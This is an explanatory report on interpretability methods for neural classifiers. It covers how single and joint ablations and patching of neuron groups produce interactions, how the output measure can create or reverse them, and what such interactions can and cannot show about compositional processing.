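# Single and joint interventions on neurons in a classifier, and what they show about compositional processing

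## Neurons, groups and interventions

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of small numerical units called neurons. An automatic training procedure uses labeled examples to adjust the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights. Programmers don't decide what each neuron does, so researchers try to find out by intervening on the trained network. They switch a neuron off or overwrite its value, and measure how the output changes. Neuroscientists would like to do the same with brains, but Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that silencing single neurons in living tissue is difficult. In an artificial network, an experimenter can silence any neuron and record how all the others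 respond.

An experimenter can also silence several neurons at once, and the result may differ from what silencing each one separately would suggest. Such a difference could mean that the network builds its answer from parts, for example that it recognizes a car by its wheels and windows. Whether this inference is sound depends on the output measure, the choice of neurons, the values that replace the missing activity, and what "building from parts" means.

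### From activations to an answer

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. In many image networks that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit.

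Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If a photograph of a car gets logits of 5 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 1 for "dog", the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, derives this property from the exponentials. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a rival, here 5 − 3 = 2 against "truck". The classifier's answer changes when the margin falls below zero.

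Accuracy is much coarser. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* defines it as the fraction of inputs whose largest logit belongs to the correct class. If removing a neuron lowers the car logit from 5 to 3.5, the margin drops from 2 to 0.5 and the probability of "car" drops to about 0.59. The classifier still answers "car", so accuracy does not change.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the margin (they call it the logit difference) for exploratory work. Counting right answers can miss a neuron that contributes substantially without reaching the threshold, or attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. Changes in probability depend on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The margin can mislead too, because it also grows when the rival's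 logit falls, so they advise looking at the individual logits as well.

### Neurons and groups

The definition of a neuron depends on the kind of layer. In a dense layer, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, a neuron is a single unit. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. This report follows *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) in counting each channel as one neuron, so switching off a neuron turns off its filter everywhere in the image. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, a neuron is one coordinate of the activation inside an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small dense network that the transformer applies at each position of the text.

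A neuron group is a set of neurons that the experimenter selects by a stated rule and intervenes on together. One common rule is to select neurons by their response to a class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 neurons in an audio classifier that were specific to both classical music and jazz. Another rule is to select neurons by the visual concept they match. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) scored each channel of a scene classifier against 1,825 concepts by how well its activations overlapped with the concept in the images. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. More than one channel matched "airplane", and channels that match the same concept make a natural group.

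Hod and colleagues instead treated the network as a graph in which larger weights are stronger links, and used an algorithm to divide it into tightly connected clusters. Neurons in the same layer end up in the same cluster when they have strong weights to and from the same neighbors. In a second version, they linked neurons whose activity rises and falls together across images.

The most direct rule is to rank neurons by their effect on the output. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removes neurons one at a time, ranks them by the accuracy lost, and checks how much this ranking overlaps with one based on weight size. Measuring every neuron this way is slow in a large network, so in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) estimate the effect by multiplying a neuron's activation by a gradient.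 The gradient measures how much a small change in that activation would change the next layer.

These rules do not select the same neurons. Barrett and colleagues report little relationship between how selective a neuron is for a class and how much overall accuracy falls without it. Rajaram and colleagues disabled four kinds of neuron groups in a network trained on composite images. Disabling random groups or groups with large weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. Disabling strongly active neurons had a clear effect, and disabling the groups with the largest estimated effect had a much greater one. A neuron can evidently be very active on pictures of wheels and still have little effect on the network's answer, so the phrase "the wheel neurons" is ambiguous without the rule used to select them.

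*NEAT* (2025), a study of language models, switches off whole clusters of neurons on the grounds that single neurons may each carry a small part of a concept and become significant only together.

### Switching off, overwriting, turning up

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, and the three usual choices of value can give different results. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.0 on the current image, an average activation of 0.8, and a weight of 1.5 on the car logit. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which lowers the logit by 3.0. Mean ablation sets it to 0.8, which lowers the logit by 1.8. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input; if that is 0.1, the logit falls by 2.85.

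Setting a neuron to zero is an arbitrary way to turn it off, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), because nothing makes zero a neutral state for a neuron. Replacing its activation with an average, or with a value from another input, stays closer to what the later layers normally receive but removes less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods remove only information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. If every reference image shows a car, mean ablation keeps the general evidence for "car" and removes only what distinguishes one car from another. How far the replacement value can distort a result is disputed.

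Patching is resampling with a chosen source. The experimenter takes two inputs that differ in one known respect, stores the activations from the first, and writes some of them into a run on the second. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from a language model, which is a classifier whose classes are the possible next words. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that respond to the language. Writing altered activations into the original run shows which neurons are necessary for the behavior, while writing original activations into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. These two sets of neurons can differ.

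An experimenter can also raise an activation above its normal value. *OrthoEraser* (2026) did this in an image generator to check the result of an ablation. Suppressing a chosen set of neurons had nearly eliminated sensitive content from the images, and boosting the same neurons made such content more likely.

### One group, the other, both

Let A be a group of wheel neurons and B a group of window neurons. The experimenter runs the same images through the network four times: untouched, without A, without B, and without either. Suppose the margin is 4 in the untouched network, 3 without A and 2.5 without B. The single effects are then 1 and 1.5. If the margin without either group is 1.5, the joint effect is 2.5, which equals the sum of the single effects, so the effects are additive. The interaction is any difference, positive or negative, between the joint effect and that sum.

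The comparison is meaningful only if the images, the replacement values and the output measure stay the same in all four runs. The groups also should not overlap, because a neuron in both A and B would count twice in the sum of the single effects but only once in the joint effect.

Removing both groups should do more damage than removing A alone, because more neurons are gone. A more useful comparison is with removing a random group of the same size. In the *OrthoEraser* experiment, the generator's output triggered 646 detections of sensitive content before any intervention. Suppressing the targeted neurons reduced the count to 5, while suppressing the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 598, so the number of neurons suppressed explains very little of the drop.

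Hod and colleagues compared removing each of their clusters of neurons with removing 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, and measured the loss of accuracy overall and for each class. An unusually large number of clusters did more damage when removed than the random sets did. But in several networks the average cluster did no more damage than the average random set, which an experimenter without controls could easily have missed. To test for an interaction between groups A and B, the matching control is a pair of random groups, one the size of A and one the size of B, removed separately and together. Without this control, a network that responds non-additively to any large loss could be mistaken for one in which A and B have a special relationship.

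Removing neurons can also improve accuracy on some classes. When *What Do Neurons Listen To?* removed the neurons for classical music and jazz, accuracy on country and pop improved, probably because those neurons had led the classifier to put some recordings in the wrong class.

### What compositional processing requires

Nearly every network combines many features to reach an answer, so combining features is too weak a test of compositional processing. A stricter notion requires separable parts, so that the network's representation of wheels can be removed while its representation of windows remains. It also requires reuse, with the same representation of wheels serving for both cars and buses. Finally, the network must combine the parts by a general rule rather than memorize a response to each combination.

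In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned similar requirements from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into experiments. They generated images of simple shapes in 18 classes with nonsense names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for instance, is a horizontal layout of ovals with clean edges. They ran five image models through four tests.

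The first test changed one feature of an image and kept everything else fixed, to check that the label changed with it. It did about 98 percent of the time. The test of reuse trained a probe, a small linear classifier that reads a concept off the network's internal representation, to detect a layout in some classes, then tested it on classes not used in training. Accuracy was around 75 percent even when the probe had trained on just one class per concept, and higher with more variety in training. The test of separability erased layout from the representation. Probes for layout then mostly failed, as expected, while probes for shape and edges mostly still worked.

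All five models failed the last test, which concerned causation. Erasing layout should have forced the classifier to guess it, with an accuracy of one third, but accuracy stayed far higher. The representation of layout could be read and removed, but the classifier was apparently getting its information from somewhere else. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "oval and horizontal" as a whole, alongside the separate parts, and use only the whole. They also acknowledge that the erasure may be at fault. It removed a single direction (a weighted combination of neurons) from the final representation, and removing more directions worsened performance for every concept. The failure therefore leaves the causal role of the parts unproven but does not rule it out.

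None of the four tests covers the general rule directly. The classifiers had training images for all 18 classes, so a network that memorized each combination could also label images correctly.

A network doesn't have to compute a conjunction to recognize a class that is defined as one. Suppose each class logit is the number of matching parts. A picture of clean, horizontal ovals gives "dax" 3 points and "blick" (clean, horizontal rectangles) 2 points. This scheme gets all 18 classes right by adding scores, without checking that the three parts are present together. By contrast, a ReLU neuron computes a conjunction if it has two inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1. Its output is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. With a bias of zero, the same neuron computes *a* + *b*.

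Either arrangement can be compositional. Adding scores is a general rule, and it works with separable parts that many classes share. But a neuron that detects one particular conjunction and contributes to only one class would not count as reuse.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

A well-known candidate for compositional processing comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its neurons by looking at the images that activate them most and reading the weights between them. They found a car-detecting neuron in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer. According to Rajaram and colleagues, the three neurons with the largest weights into it respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights also encode the positions of these parts, so the car neuron responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

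The parts therefore have their own neurons, one layer before the neuron for the whole. The weights into one car neuron don't show whether the network reuses those part neurons for other objects, such as buses. Rajaram and colleagues found some evidence of reuse in their network for composite images, where each class pairs two objects. Neurons for "tabby" (a striped cat) belonged to both the group for tabby-with-joystick and the group for tabby-with-pajamas.

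Silencing the three car-part neurons may leave plenty of evidence for "car", because the method of Rajaram and colleagues recovered the original neurons and also found additional car-detecting ones in all three layers they examined. The layer after mixed4c has no pure car detector. The car signal there is spread over neurons that respond mainly to dogs, an arrangement that Olah and colleagues call superposition. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. A group chosen in that layer for its response to cars would also carry information about dogs, and removing it could lower the margins of both.

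The list of inputs also doesn't determine how the neuron combines them. The car neuron computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, like the two-input neuron above. With a strongly negative bias, it might activate only when wheels and windows appear together, but with a less negative bias, wheels alone would partly activate it.

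## Theory: what a joint effect can reveal

Removing the inputs to InceptionV1's car neuron one at a time and then together helps show whether the neuron needs several car parts at once or just one of them, because the joint effect differs between the two cases.

Let *E*(A) be the drop in the output measure when an experimenter removes group A, and let *E*(AB) be the drop when the experimenter removes A and B together. The interaction is

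*I*(A, B) = *E*(AB) − *E*(A) − *E*(B).

The effects are super-additive if the interaction is positive and sub-additive if it is negative. The same formula can be written as [*E*(AB) − *E*(B)] − *E*(A), where the part in brackets is the effect of removing A from a network that has already lost B. So A matters more in the absence of B if the interaction is positive, and less if it is negative. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) interpret the sign this way in their analysis of patching experiments in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

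### Additive, conjunction and backup circuits

Suppose groups A and B have activations *a* and *b*, both equal to 1 on some image, and removing a group sets its activation to 0. The output could depend on *a* and *b* in several ways.

In an additive circuit, the output is *a* + *b*. It starts at 2. Removing either group alone lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 0.

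In a conjunction, the output is ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 only when both groups are active. Removing A, B or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so all three effects are 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Removing both groups has no more effect than removing one, even though the network needs both, because the first removal already lowers the output to 0.

In a backup circuit, the output is the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*, so either group alone is enough to keep it at 1. Removing only A or only B therefore changes nothing, while removing both lowers the output to 0. The three effects are 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is +1.

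In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements ADDER, AND and OR gates, and treat them as the elements that make up any circuit in a language model.

Real neurons can fall between these cases. Suppose wheels contribute 3 to the input of the car neuron and windows contribute 2. With a bias of 0, the neuron's activation is 5, and removing wheels, windows or both lowers it by 3, 2 or 5 respectively, so the effects are additive. With a bias of −4, the activation is 1 and any removal brings it to 0, so the neuron is a strict conjunction with an interaction of −1. With a bias of −2.5, the activation is 2.5. It falls to 0 without wheels, to 0.5 without windows and to 0 without both, so the effects are 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and the interaction is −2. This interaction is larger in magnitude than the strict conjunction's, although the neuron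 still responds weakly to wheels alone. The size of an interaction is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the joint effect, which is 1 for the strict conjunction and 2.5 here.

A single ReLU neuron's activation can't show the backup pattern if both inputs increase it. The neuron's response is flat and then rises in a straight line, so each input adds at least as much when the other is present as when it is absent. Backup requires a response that levels off, which two ReLU neurons can produce together, for example as ReLU(*a* + *b*) − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

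### Switching groups on

An experimenter can also start with both groups inactive, switch on one or both, and measure how much the output rises. In the conjunction, switching on either group alone does nothing because the other is still inactive, while switching on both raises the output by 1. These effects of 0, 0 and 1 match those of removal in the backup circuit. In the backup circuit, switching on either group is enough, so the effects are 1, 1 and 1.

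| Circuit | Remove A, B, both | Interaction | Switch on A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| Backup | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

The reversal doesn't depend on these particular circuits. Let *Y*(1,1) be the output with both groups active, *Y*(1,0) the output with only A active, and so on. The interaction for switching on is *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,1) + *Y*(0,0). The interaction for removal has the same four terms with every sign reversed. A report of a "super-additive" or "synergistic" effect is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the experimenter switched the groups on or removed them.

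Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point about single interventions. They imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a neuron that needs both words. Corrupting the signal from either word breaks the completion, so removal identifies both inputs. Restoring one signal in a corrupted run has no effect while the other is still corrupted, so restoration identifies neither. In a backup circuit, where either component is enough, restoring one component at a time identifies both, while removing one at a time identifies neither.

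Chen and colleagues use this difference to sort connections. They classify a connection as part of a conjunction if it matters only under removal, as part of a backup arrangement if it matters only when switched on, and as additive if it matters in both directions. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combination of methods. The labels depend on how many connections each method selects. If removal selects many more connections than switching on, some additive connections will be mislabeled as conjunctions.

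The exact reversal also assumes that both experiments pass through the same four states, which is not guaranteed in a real network. Suppose group A feeds group B, and only B feeds the output. Removing A deprives B of its input, so the removal effects are 1, 1 and 1, just as in a conjunction. But in a run where both groups start out inactive, switching on A also activates B, so the effects of switching on A, B or both are again 1, 1 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda count such serial dependence as an AND structure, but the two groups here are stages of one signal rather than two parts that the network combines. Choosing both groups from the same layer avoids the problem in an ordinary feed-forward network, since neurons in the same layer don't feed each other.

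### Interactions that come from the measure

The circuits above have one obvious output, but in a classifier the experimenter has to choose which output to measure. That choice can create an interaction even where the network only adds the neurons' effects.

Suppose the margin is 4 and two neurons contribute 3 each. Removing either neuron leaves a margin of 1, so the classifier still gives the right answer. Removing both leaves a margin of −2, and the answer flips. The effects on the margin are 3, 3 and 6, which is additive. But if the experimenter only records whether the answer is correct, the effects are 0, 0 and 1, as in a backup circuit. With a starting margin of 2, the network would combine the neurons in the same way, but each removal alone would flip the answer and the effects would be 1, 1 and 1, as in a conjunction.

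Accuracy over a set of images combines these cases. Suppose the two neurons contribute 3 each on 100 images that the intact network classifies correctly. The margin is below 3 on 20 images, between 3 and 6 on 30, and above 6 on 50. Removing either neuron alone lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 50, so the interaction is +10 points. If the margin were below 3 on 30 images and between 3 and 6 on 20, the interaction would be −10 points. The sign depends only on how many images lie in each range.

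Probabilities show the same effect in a milder form. With two classes and margins of 6, 3, 3 and 0 in the four runs, the probabilities of the correct class are about 0.998, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.5. Each removal alone lowers the probability by 0.045, and both together lower it by 0.498. This looks a lot like backup, although each removal lowers the margin by 3 whether or not the other has been made.

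A second example shows that two common measures can disagree about the sign of the interaction. A hypothetical classifier labels images that each contain one of five animals and one of five objects. Each animal appears with four of the objects and each object with four of the animals, which makes 20 classes. Group A represents the animal and group B the object. If the experimenter removes A, the network can still use the object to narrow the options to four classes, and it picks one of them at random. Its accuracy drops from 1 to 1/4. Removing B has the same effect. Without both groups, the network picks at random from all 20 classes and its accuracy is 1/20. The drops are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.95, so the interaction is −0.55.

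The usual training measure is log-loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It starts at 0 and rises to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when either group is removed alone, and to ln 20 ≈ 3.00 when both are removed. The single effects sum to 2.77, so the interaction is about +0.22. The effects in these four runs are therefore slightly super-additive in log-loss, although they are clearly sub-additive in accuracy.

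The 0.22 equals ln(5/4). It arises because each animal rules out one of the five objects, so knowing one part gives a little information about the other, which acts as a very weak backup. If all 25 combinations existed, the log-loss would rise by ln 5 for each single removal and by ln 25 for both, which is exactly additive. Accuracy would still be strongly sub-additive, falling by 0.8 for each single removal and by 0.96 for both.

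A network that adds up points for matching parts, as in the "dax" example, would behave in this way if each part were worth a large number of points *s*. Its margin against any fixed rival is additive. Against a class that shares neither part, for example, the margin is 2*s* in the intact network, *s* after one removal and 0 after both. But some experimenters use the margin against whichever rival currently has the highest logit. That margin is *s* in the intact network, because the strongest rival shares one part with the correct class, and 0 after any removal, because some rival then ties with the correct class. Each single removal and the joint removal therefore lower the margin by the same amount, *s*, which looks like a conjunction. To avoid this, experimenters should measure the margin against the same rival in all four runs.

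Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the margin in transformers for a structural reason. A transformer adds its components' outputs together, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the sum. A component can easily add 1 to a margin, but it can't easily add 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability also depends on what all the other components contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda find that most patching effects are additive in logits. The margin is therefore a reasonable default, although it may not be the right scale for every question.

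### Which interactions survive a change of scale

This problem also arises in psychology. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, discussed a hypothetical memory experiment in which people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in one condition, and the gap grows with time. Researchers care about the quality of the stored information, but they measure only the probability of a correct response, so the growing gap may not mean that people forget faster in the other condition. Loftus drew four rising curves that could relate the two quantities. The interaction also held for the quality of information under two of the curves, but it vanished under the third and reversed under the fourth. The simpler conclusions, that one condition is better and that memory gets worse with time, held under all four.

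*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the idea with a drive of 100 km. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so equal changes in speed produce unequal changes in time. The paper calls an interaction removable if some increasing transformation of the scale would make the effects additive. It classifies only four of the 66 interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

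An interaction between two neuron groups is removable, however large it is on the original scale, if the untouched network has the highest output, the network with both groups removed has the lowest, and the two single removals fall strictly in between. If the single removals give different outputs, we can relabel the four outputs 3, 2, 1 and 0 from highest to lowest. The single effects are then 1 and 2, and the joint effect is their sum, 3, so no interaction remains. If the single removals give equal outputs, the labels 2, 1, 1 and 0 also remove the interaction.

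The strict conjunction and strict backup patterns don't have this ordering, because some of their outputs are equal. In the conjunction, the output is high in the untouched network and equally low in the other three runs. A strictly increasing transformation keeps equal values equal and keeps the high value above the low one. If the distance between them becomes *d*, all three effects are *d* and the interaction is −*d*. In the backup circuit, the output is high in three runs and low in one, so the effects become 0, 0 and *d* and the interaction is +*d*. The transformation can therefore change the size of each interaction but can't reverse or remove it, so Loftus counts such patterns as interpretable.

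In practice the equalities never hold exactly. Suppose the output is 10 for the untouched network, 9 after either single removal and 0 after both. This looks like slightly incomplete backup, but the effects become additive if 10, 9 and 0 are relabeled as 2, 1 and 0. That relabeling makes the gap between 9 and 10 as large as the gap between 0 and 9, which would be strange for a margin but is reasonable for a probability near 1, as the example with margins of 6, 3 and 0 showed. Whether a near-backup pattern is evidence of backup therefore depends on how well one knows the scale.

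Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable". They warn that a statistically insignificant difference between two conditions doesn't show that they are equal. The problem is worst when performance is near perfect or at chance, because real differences are then hard to detect.

The argument that backup survives rescaling requires a strictly increasing scale, and accuracy isn't one. Correctness on a single image is a step function of the margin. Margins of 4 and 1 both count as correct, so the additive network with a margin of 4 produces the backup pattern. A network that is already guessing can't lose more accuracy, so if intervening on either of two groups of neurons reduces the network to guessing, the pair produces the conjunction pattern whatever the groups do. Loftus excluded both situations by assuming that no probability in the experiment was 0 or 1.

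Averaging over images adds another difficulty, because average accuracy isn't a function of the average margin. Two groups might also act as backups on some images and as a conjunction on others, and a mean interaction of zero would hide both. Computing the interaction for each image before averaging is safer.

Geneticists have a similar problem with epistasis, or interactions between mutations. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) considers a hidden trait with few interactions that passes through an increasing nonlinear function before it is measured. In its simulation, the trait involved eight sites, each interacting with only two others, but an exponential transformation produced interactions among many more combinations of sites. The paper proposes recovering the order of the hidden values, which the transformation preserves. *Functional bottlenecks can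 emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) distinguishes this "global" epistasis from "network" epistasis, which no single transformation can remove. It recommends fitting one global function first and modeling only what remains.

The same procedure makes sense for neurons. A single rescaling that has to work for every pair of groups is much more constrained than a separate rescaling for each pair, which could explain away almost any interaction.

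Graded interventions allow a further test of whether two groups of neurons, A and B, combine additively. An experimenter could run each group at full, half and zero activation, which gives nine outputs instead of four. Loftus describes a test for such designs called double cancellation. Suppose the output is higher with B full and A half than with B half and A full (0.70 against 0.65 in Loftus's example), and higher with B half and A zero than with B zero and A half (0.45 against 0.35). If some increasing transformation of the output makes the groups additive, adding the two inequalities cancels the half-strength terms, so the output must also be higher with B alone at full strength than with A alone at full strength. Outputs of 0.50 for B alone and 0.40 for A alone pass the test. Outputs of 0.50 and 0.55 fail it, and then no increasing transformation can remove the interaction. Unlike the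 backup pattern, this test doesn't require any two outputs to be exactly equal.

### Three or more groups

With three groups, the joint effect can include something that no pair reveals. The three-way interaction is what remains after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

*I*(A, B, C) = *E*(ABC) − *E*(AB) − *E*(AC) − *E*(BC) + *E*(A) + *E*(B) + *E*(C).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for patching, in which the effect of intervening on any set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more. The interaction for a subset is the sum of the effects of all the sets inside it, including itself, with signs that alternate by set size. The proof is that, in the total, the effect of every smaller set appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and cancels, so only the joint effect of the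 full set remains. The decomposition holds for any network and any output measure, so a nonzero term is not, by itself, evidence of a particular mechanism.

Wheels, windows and car body could be backups for one another, so that any one of them is enough to keep the output at 1. The output could instead require all three. In a mixed circuit, it requires the body and either wheels or windows.

| Circuit (A wheels, B windows, C body) | Single effects A, B, C | Joint effects AB, AC, BC | Effect ABC | Pairwise interactions AB, AC, BC | Three-way interaction |
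|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +1 |
| All three needed | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | −1, −1, −1 | +1 |
| Body, with wheels or windows | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +1, 0, 0 | −1 |

An experimenter who tested only single groups and pairs in the first circuit would find no effect and might conclude that the network ignores wheels, windows and bodies. The three-way interaction is +1 both when any part is enough and when all are needed, so the rule for reading the sign of a pairwise interaction doesn't apply to it. In the mixed circuit, the car body has no pairwise interaction with either of the other parts, even though the output needs the body and at least one of them.

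Merging wheels and windows into one group and comparing it with the body restores the simpler reading. When any part is enough, removing either the merged group or the body alone has no effect, and removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is +1. For each of the other two circuits, all three removals have an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use this idea to search for backups. They remove a known set of components and measure how much the effect of each remaining candidate changes. They prove that this change equals the sum of the interactions, of every order, that link the candidate to the removed set. The method requires only two runs per candidate, plus two reference runs that all candidates share. However, interactions of opposite signs can cancel, so a neuron that acts as a backup for one member of the set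 and forms a conjunction with another could appear unrelated to both.

They also prove that measurements on the intact network may fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the backup circuit above, with both activations at 1, neither removing B nor changing it slightly has any effect. An active neuron with no connection to the output gives the same results. B's effect appears only when the experimenter removes A. A list of neurons with large single effects can therefore omit neurons needed to explain a joint effect.

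Measuring every interaction among *n* groups takes 2^*n* runs, one for each subset, including the empty one. That is 1,024 runs for 10 groups and more than a million for 20. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, few enough to test on a modest set of images, but more than 10^154 subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that exact methods are intractable for current models. Researchers therefore test selected groups, or sample combinations and summarize the results with quantities such as Shapley values, which average a neuron's effect over many combinations of the others.

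### When interactions have to be small

The decomposition allows for a very large number of interactions, but many of them may be close to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a limit on the size of the interaction between a single component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. A transformer always has such a bypass, because each component adds its output to a running total that continues past it.

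They consider four runs, in which the component has its original or altered value and the bypass has its original or altered value. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output and δ_B the change in the bypass. The interaction between them, defined with the sign for switching on, is

INT = δ_M^T *H* δ_B,

where *H* is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how quickly the slope of a function changes. It follows that

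|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature).

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the later layers receive the sum *z* of the two signals and compute *z*². If the signals raise *z* from 0 by 3 and by 2, the interaction is 5² − 3² − 2² + 0² = 12. This equals 3 × 2 × 2, the two changes multiplied by the second derivative of *z*². Halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter. If the later layers computed an affine function such as 4*z* + 1, the interaction would be 21 − 13 − 9 + 1 = 0, because affine functions have no curvature and each change has the same effect whatever the starting value of *z*.

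The derivation assumes only that two changes add up before the later layers process them, so it also applies to two neuron groups in one layer. The derivation also implies that the replacement value affects the size of the interaction. If two neurons each have an activation of 2.0 and a mean activation of 0.8, zero ablation changes each by 2.0 and mean ablation changes each by 1.2. With constant curvature, the interaction would be almost three times as large under zero ablation. Two studies that use different replacement values could therefore report quite different interactions in the same network.

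The response of a network of ReLU neurons consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so it has no curvature in the usual sense. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is still exactly zero if the later computation is affine across the region between the four runs. For layers that contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, this holds if every later neuron that is on in one run is on in all of them. An interaction in the logits of such a network therefore comes from later neurons that switch on or off between runs. For example, the conjunction neuron receives an input of 1 when both groups are active, 0 when one is and −1 when neither is, so it crosses its threshold between runs.

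The interaction can also vanish when the later computation isn't affine, as long as it processes the two changes separately and adds the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this in transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that translates a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. In 99 of the 129 compiled programs they examined, the interaction between a component and its bypass was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

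The explanation is that Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the running total, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation uses the component's output together with something else that also changed, for example when it compares two counts. The same researchers measured clear positive and negative interactions in GPT-2, an ordinary trained language model.

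Most of the compiled Tracr programs show no interaction of this kind, even though they compute their answers from separately stored variables by explicit rules, which is about as compositional as a network can be. A researcher who treats a lack of interaction as evidence against composition could therefore be badly wrong. The measurement concerns a component and everything that bypasses it, so it doesn't rule out interactions between particular pairs of components.

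### From a joint effect to a claim about composition

The claim that a network composes parts because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects rests on four premises:

1. Removing both groups lowers the output by more than the sum of the two single drops.
2. The excess comes from the way the network combines the groups, and not from the output measure.
3. A network that shows such an excess needs both groups at once.
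4. A network that needs both groups at once computes its answer from separate, reusable parts by a general rule.

Premise 1 is a matter of measurement, and the excess has to be larger than the one that random pairs of groups produce.

Premise 2 often fails when the measure is accuracy or probability, as the additive examples showed. It is safer to use the margin against a fixed rival, or the activation of a later neuron thought to combine the parts, such as the car neuron, but neither measure is fully reliable. If the car neuron feeds a backup arrangement later in the network, its activation could show a conjunction while the margin does not.

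Premise 3 is false, however accurately the effects are measured. If the network strictly needs both groups, removing them together has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A larger joint effect suggests that the groups can substitute for each other, or that there is a threshold. The premise probably seems plausible because it is true of switching groups on, where a conjunction does give more than the sum. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from an excess under removal that the network needs both groups.

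An excess doesn't show that the network fails to compose parts, either. Suppose the network recognizes a car by computing a conjunction of wheels and windows, and two groups of neurons both represent wheels. Removing both groups would have a super-additive effect because each is a backup for the other. If the two groups represented different parts, the excess could mean that either part is enough for the network to recognize a car, and "wheels or windows" is also a way of combining parts.

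Premise 4 is too strong, because a conjunction is neither sufficient nor necessary for a general rule. In the example with animals and objects, a network that memorized each of the 20 pairs with its own neuron would produce effects of 1, 1 and 1 without having a general rule. The network that adds points for matching parts has a rule that would extend to the five missing pairs, yet its margins are additive.

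A more modest claim, that the network needs A and B together, does have a recognizable pattern of effects. Removing A, removing B and removing both should each lower the output by about the same amount, but not to chance level. Switching on A or B alone from an inactive baseline should do little, while switching on both should restore the output. The switching-on test rules out the serial chain, in which either group is enough to restore the output. Random pairs of groups should not show the same pattern.

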